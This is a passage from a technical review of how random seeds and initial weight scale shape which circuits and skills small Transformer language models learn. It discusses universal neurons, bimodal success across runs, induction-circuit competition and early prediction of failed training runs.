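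Low overlap between two seeds' circuits is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, unless repeated searches of one seed overlap clearly more. This objection doesn't apply to the stability scores of Bali and colleagues, who compared all the heads without searching for a circuit. It also doesn't explain the smaller counts that He and colleagues found, because they tested every head individually and, where they reported a minimum of three heads, all 10,296 pairs.

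### Individual neurons

Most neurons (the hidden units of feed-forward blocks) have no close counterpart in a model trained from another seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others.

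To correct for the advantage of choosing the best match, Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the search on random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the best correlation found there. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best mixture reaches 0.25, the neuron's excess correlation is 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5. They acknowledge that this cutoff is arbitrary.

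By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) in a GPT-2 Medium model were universal. The share was about the same in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Many universal neurons had a clear role, such as responding to a comma just before the current token or lowering the probability of numbers that could be years. A neuron with a close match in one other seed usually had close matches in the rest too.

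*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent at step 100,000 to 5.7 per cent at step 300,000. More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and this rate was lowest in the middle layers.

Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means that about 94 per cent of the neurons hardly affect the predictions, which is difficult to believe. The result would be more plausible if they ablated equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons, but it would then show only that a universal neuron matters more on average than a non-universal one.

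## What decides whether a run learns a skill, and by which route?

Runs that learn the same skill can use different attention heads for it, but some runs don't learn it. These failures are easy to miss because every run may score close to 100 per cent on inputs like the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, performance can depend on the model's width and depth, the scale of its initial weights, and how those weights interact with the order of the training data.

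### Two clusters of runs

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on two tasks that test length generalisation. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the main test used 60. In the addition task, the model writes the digits of a sum from right to left, so 34 + 28 gives 2, then 6. A label before each digit marks its place. Training went up to 35 digits and the main test used 40.

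Zhao and colleagues trained each model size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They varied width and depth separately. The counting models had either four layers and widths from 64 to 1,024, or a width of 512 and one to eight layers. Every attention head had 64 dimensions, so wider models had more heads. They scored an answer as correct only if every token was correct.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, with either very low or very high accuracy on the longer inputs. The smallest models all failed. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at a width of 128 in the other, and they already scored far above the failed runs.

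Zhao and colleagues suggest that successes appear once a model has the minimum capacity the task requires. The one-layer counting models fit this idea, since they were nearly perfect at the training lengths but every seed failed on sequences of 60. Still, a success rate of 1 per cent would produce 250 failures in a row about 8 per cent of the time, so success at that size could be rare rather than impossible. Successes may also appear more gradually with width than the results suggest, because the experiment tested no width between 64 and 128, and that step quadruples the parameters in each layer.

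Two clusters could come from two mechanisms that work equally well at the training lengths, as in the sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues didn't look inside their models, so nobody knows whether the same explanation applies to counting and addition.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

Researchers often plot a benchmark score against model size using one run per size. The score sometimes stays low and then jumps, which they call emergence. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a jump can come from a gradual change in the probability of success. The table shows a made-up example.

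| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 60% |
| Score of a failed run | 5% | 5% |
| Score of a successful run | 80% | 85% |
| Mean score of all runs | 12.5% | 53% |
| Most common score | 5% | 85% |

The larger model's mean score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 5, or 53 per cent. The most common score jumps by 80 points, even though successful runs improve by only 5. If the success rate rose steadily between the two sizes, the most common score would jump when the rate passed 50 per cent.

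A researcher who trained one run of each size would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which would look like emergence. Both models would fail in 36 per cent of cases and both would succeed in 6 per cent. In the remaining 4 per cent, the larger model would appear worse.

The addition results broadly followed this pattern. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs also changed gradually, except between two and three layers, where successes first appeared.

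Zhao and colleagues also searched their counting runs for the seed whose scores jumped most abruptly with size and the seed whose scores rose most steadily, and found clear examples of both. These are extremes chosen from 250 seeds. Models of different widths can't share a full set of initial weights, even with the same seed number, so each curve is more like a series of separate draws than the development of one model.

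### Width and the chance of success

As the four-layer models became wider, their mean score on counting fell over an intermediate range of widths and then recovered. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, meaning those above 50 per cent accuracy. The average score of successful runs kept rising. Adding layers at a fixed width caused no such dip.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why models of intermediate width fail more often. All widths used the same learning rate, but a rate too high for wide models should have hurt the widest ones most, and those failed less often than the intermediate ones. Repeating the series with a learning rate tuned for each width would show how much of the difference remains.

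The cellular-automaton models of Guo and Liu also failed in one of three runs at each of the two largest widths. This is weak evidence of how width affects the failure rate, because one failure in three is compatible with any true rate between about 1 and 91 per cent.

There is some reason to expect width to help. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and feed-forward weights of two-layer models at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. The table shows median test accuracy over ten initialisations.

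| Task | Width 1,024, inner layers frozen | Width 16, inner layers frozen | Width 16, all weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Their explanation is that a wide random network already performs many computations in different small subspaces, and training the embeddings moves the inputs into a useful one. In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles, as in fully trained models. A wide model may therefore start closer to a working mechanism. But the wide models also had 64 times as many trainable embedding weights. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training uses the same subspaces, and it doesn't explain the dip in counting.

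### Does the scoring create the clusters?

As in the sorting experiments, exact-match scoring can exaggerate small differences. If a model independently has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of 60 tokens right, it gives a fully correct answer only 5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per token, it does so 94 per cent of the time. Runs whose token accuracy varied smoothly between 95 and 99.9 per cent could therefore look like a mixture of failures and successes.

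To answer this objection, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score. For each test sequence, they took the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token, then averaged these values over the sequences. The runs often still formed two clusters in both tasks, so the hard cutoff in exact match can't fully explain the clusters.

The new score is still strict, because a single bad token determines the result for a whole sequence. A model that gives 59 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.01 scores 0.01. The average loss per token would be a harder test of the two-cluster account, because it weights every token equally. If its distribution across runs also had two peaks, the difference between successful and failed runs would clearly not depend on how the tokens are combined into a score.

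### How many successes rule out failure?

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a design always works. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n successes leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 0.05 and solve for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs, this gives 1 − 0.549, or 45 per cent. A design with that failure rate would still produce five successes in a row about one time in 20.

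| Runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n. The same table applies to rare successes if we swap "success" and "failure". At a success rate of 10 per cent, five runs would all fail 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

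When some seeds succeed and others fail, a small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine seeds of one language-model design produced a usable model, which the paper describes as roughly a coin flip. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 14 to 79 per cent. Oskin similarly had three failures in eight runs. These failures affected the whole model, whereas the counting models that failed still worked well at the training lengths. With 250 runs and a failure rate near 50 per cent, the interval would extend only about 6 percentage points to either side, which is why Zhao and colleagues could follow changes in the success rate from one size to the next.

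### Two clusters in language models

To test language models without pretraining hundreds of them, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 20 different sets of random weights for each mixture. They evaluated the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

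When 5 per cent of the training examples were multiple-choice questions, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score for random guessing. Once the share passed 20 per cent, all 20 runs scored above 25 per cent. A run that scores near zero does worse than guessing, so it isn't reliably giving one of the listed options. The clusters therefore mostly reflect whether a run had learned the answer format rather than how much it knew about the subjects.

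At the 10 per cent mixture, all 20 runs of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded. Size may not be the only reason, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. When they reduced the share of questions to between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, the larger model's scores changed gradually and did not form two clear clusters. Scores therefore do not always split into two clusters, even on one benchmark and within one family of models.

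*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in the PolyPythias, which were trained from scratch, some skills appear abruptly and at random during training, when a model learns the attention patterns that the task needs. This could explain why two runs with similar losses differ on a skill at the same checkpoint, since one of them may not have learned the pattern yet. With ten seeds per size, however, the success rates remain imprecise.

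A larger experiment suggests that the seed can also affect what a model learns later. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one on the same task. Accuracy on cases unlike the fine-tuning data ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar cases predicted which models would generalise. The losses were similar, and runs that never generalised did as well on familiar cases as runs that did.

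The researchers then combined the initialisations of ten runs with the data orders of the same runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its initialisation would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other initialisations. Good results therefore depended on the particular combination of initialisation and data order. Loss measurements by Kim and colleagues also suggested this, but with only five runs per condition. If this holds more widely, reusing the initial weights of a successful run won't reliably produce another success.

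### Confining training to a few coordinates

Even when every run succeeds, the initial weights may determine which mechanism each one learns. Musat and colleagues could study this closely for induction because they proved that training on such tasks can be confined to a few interpretable coordinates.

Their tasks consist of short blocks of tokens, such as "a b, g h, a", after which the model should predict b. The proof relies on a symmetry in the data. Renaming the tokens consistently gives another sequence that is just as likely, so the average gradient can't favour particular tokens.

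Suppose 16 common tokens form eight pairs that usually appear together, such as "Alan" and "Turing". A matrix that relates these tokens has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. If the pairs are interchangeable, those entries can take only three values: one for a token and itself, one for a token and its partner, and one for two unrelated tokens. Subtracting the mean from the embeddings removes the effect of the value for unrelated tokens, which leaves two numbers.

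The positions of the blocks are random, so a similar argument applies to them. With two-token blocks, a head can match a position with itself or with the one before it. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, this gives

- 4 coordinates for the first head, which can match a token with itself or its partner, or a position with itself or the previous one
- 16 for the second head, which has the same four options, but can form both its query and its key from either the original vector or the one the first head copied (4 × 2 × 2)
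- 8 for the output, which can read any of four stored vectors and predict either the token it finds or that token's partner.

The total is 28 coordinates, compared with about 50,000 trainable weights. By the theorem, if a model's weights are a combination of these 28 actions, the average gradient is too. Gradient descent that starts in this 28-dimensional space, called an invariant manifold, therefore never leaves it.

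Only four of the 28 coordinates grew appreciably in a trained model. Three of them, one in each layer and one in the output, form an induction head. The fourth predicts the current token's habitual partner from memory. With only the three induction coordinates, the model scored 75 per cent on pairs that could be predicted only from the context, compared with 77 per cent for the full model. Removing any one of the three reduced the score to 5 per cent or less. With only the memory coordinate, the model scored 99 per cent on habitual pairs and 1 per cent on the others.

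The training data influence which of these mechanisms develops. Memory appears first, and it then slows the growth of the induction head because it already answers many of the questions. Musat and colleagues prove that, with a large vocabulary and a strong memory, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, and f_v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. Repeating the relevant pair several times in a long context has the opposite effect, multiplying the gradient by roughly the number of repetitions.

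### Three competing induction circuits

A three-layer model with one head per layer can form an induction circuit from any pair of layers. To find out what determines which pair forms the circuit, Musat and colleagues varied two starting values: how strongly layer 2 matches tokens with what layer 1 copied, and how strongly layer 3 matches tokens with what layer 2 copied. For each of several thousand seeds, they drew both values at random between 0 and 0.6 and set all other coordinates to zero.

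After training, they kept the three coordinates of one circuit at a time and measured the loss. The circuit with the lowest loss counted as the winner.

| Winning circuit | Starting values that favoured it |
| --- | --- |
| Layers 2 and 3 | A strong match between layers 2 and 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | A stronger match between layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong values for both matches |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parts started out strong, which is the simplest prediction. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a match that it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both its own match and a competitor's to start out strong.

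Musat and colleagues explain this by cooperation and competition between circuits. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 1 and 3 both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so they can develop together, and the boundary between them on the map of starting values is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token instead. It competes with the other two, and its boundaries with them are sharp. A strong match between layers 2 and 3 could indirectly help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by suppressing the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves of 12 seeds seem to support this account, but a direct test would be to suppress one circuit during training and check whether the predicted competing circuit grows.

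Because the boundaries are sharp, a tiny change in the starting values can change the mechanism, though most changes make no difference. Gatmiry and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the relative scale of two layers in sorting. But the map doesn't show how often each circuit would form from an ordinary random start. The seeds varied only two numbers, and after every step Musat and colleagues forced the weights back onto seven chosen coordinates. An ordinary start gives small random values to all seven coordinates and to many other weights.

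The theorem is also limited to attention-only models with fixed, perpendicular embeddings and fixed output–value matrices, and it uses the average gradient over all possible data. Musat and colleagues discuss extending it to feed-forward blocks and trainable value matrices, but they only sketch the argument for the value matrices.

More importantly, Musat and colleagues prove that a model on the 28-dimensional space stays there, but they don't prove that a model elsewhere moves towards it. A ball rolling exactly along the top of a ridge also stays on it, but a slight push sends the ball down the side. Only their experiments show that ordinary training brings the weights closer to the space. These results are encouraging for small attention-only models, but they don't establish that the same happens in a standard language model.

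### The scale of all the initial weights

The overall scale of the initial weights can also determine whether a model memorises examples or learns a rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used four symbols that each stand for an operation: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Given 23 followed by a and b, the model should answer 29. The training data contained every ordered pair of symbols except c d and d c, 14 of the 16 in all. To handle the two missing pairs, a model has to combine operations it has seen only in other pairs.

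They set the standard deviation of the initial weights to d^−γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 64 inputs, the three settings below give standard deviations of 0.44, 0.125 and 0.036.

| γ | New examples of familiar pairs | Unseen pairs | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Poor | Poor | Individual examples |
| 0.5 | Good | Poor | A separate rule for each pair |
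| 0.8 | Good | Good | One rule for each symbol |

To check whether a model worked step by step, Zhang and colleagues blocked information about the second symbol. They then compared the outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as "23 a" and "27 b", which both give 28 after one step. Models with small initial weights gave similar outputs for such inputs, as expected if they compute the intermediate result. The outputs were much less alike in models that had learned a separate rule for each pair of symbols.

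Zhang and colleagues argue that small initial weights and strong weight decay favour simpler solutions. They tested a prediction of this by adding pairs that broke the rules. As the number of exceptions grew, models with small initial weights took longer to fit the data, while models with large initial weights took about the same time regardless of the number. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model learn differently. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) traces the preference for rules to the embeddings, because small initial weights let the distribution of each token's answers shape them.

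The main results are averages over three seeds, which can hide a split between high and low scores. An average of 60 per cent might come from three runs near 60 per cent, or from two at 90 per cent and one at zero. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained 12 seeds at each of several scales on a similar task, where each symbol stands for a random reordering of 16 items. Ali uses γ for the scale itself, so a larger γ means larger weights. At the smallest scale, half of 1/√d, only 8 of the 12 seeds got more than half of the unseen pairs right, and the other four scored between 18 and 27 per cent. At 1.1 times 1/√d, all 12 succeeded.

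If the two scales had the same failure rate, a difference of four failures would still arise about 9 per cent of the time. Accuracy on unseen pairs was also lower at the smallest scale in Ali's other experiments, which makes the difference more convincing. The results don't match the rule that smaller weights are always better. At a scale of about 1/√d, most of Ali's models succeeded, but Zhang and colleagues' models failed on unseen pairs. The tasks and the weight decay differed, so the best scale probably depends on both.

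If Ali's estimate of the growth rate is right, unlucky initial weights explain the four failures better than too little training does. Ali's theory is that a mechanism spread over two layers grows slowly from small weights, so some runs may run out of time. But Ali estimates that, at the smallest scale, the mechanism should be half grown after about 640 of the 20,000 steps, which would have left the four runs plenty of time. Training them for longer would be an easy way to check.

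### Early signs of success or failure

How early an outcome can be predicted depends on when it becomes fixed. Ali tested when this happens by switching on weight decay for only part of training, at a scale where success was common. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Weight decay | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0–5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 400–5,400 | 93% |
| Steps 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
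| Steps 15,000–20,000 | 74% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The results do not strongly support Ali's conclusions that weight decay has no effect at the start and that a model's outcome is decided within a limited window. Decay in steps 0–5,000 and decay in steps 400–5,400 overlap for 4,600 steps, so if decay had no effect in the first 400 steps, both should have helped. It seems more likely that strong decay at the very start does some harm. The late result also shows that the outcome of many runs could still change after three quarters of training. The paper's introduction gives chance-level accuracy for this late window, which contradicts the 74 per cent in its results.

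Ali also tried to predict the final outcome from how evenly each attention layer's value matrix used its available directions 20 per cent of the way through training. Across 40 runs, this measure's rank correlation with final accuracy was only 0.25. Successful runs tended to have intermediate values, but the runs covered five strengths of weight decay, and the measure mainly separated those settings. The result therefore doesn't show that the measure can distinguish good seeds from bad ones when everything else is the same.

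*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) covers early prediction for other kinds of network but leaves the same gap, because its data contain no two runs that differ only by seed. Training maps identified the failed PolyPythias, but predictions from partial runs became reliable only near the end. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, the four unusable models failed in different ways. One used almost a single direction in its early layers, while another spread its vectors over more than 130. All four had layers whose outputs pointed away from the directions the unembedding reads, and none of the five usable models did. This could be a helpful warning sign, but the only evidence for it is the nine runs that suggested it.

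For a better test, researchers could save checkpoints from a few hundred runs of one design that succeeds about half the time, such as one of Zhao and colleagues' counting models. They could then fit a predictor to half of the seeds and test it on the rest at each checkpoint. If attention patterns predicted success before the scores on longer inputs began to rise, they could stop runs that were likely to fail early in training.
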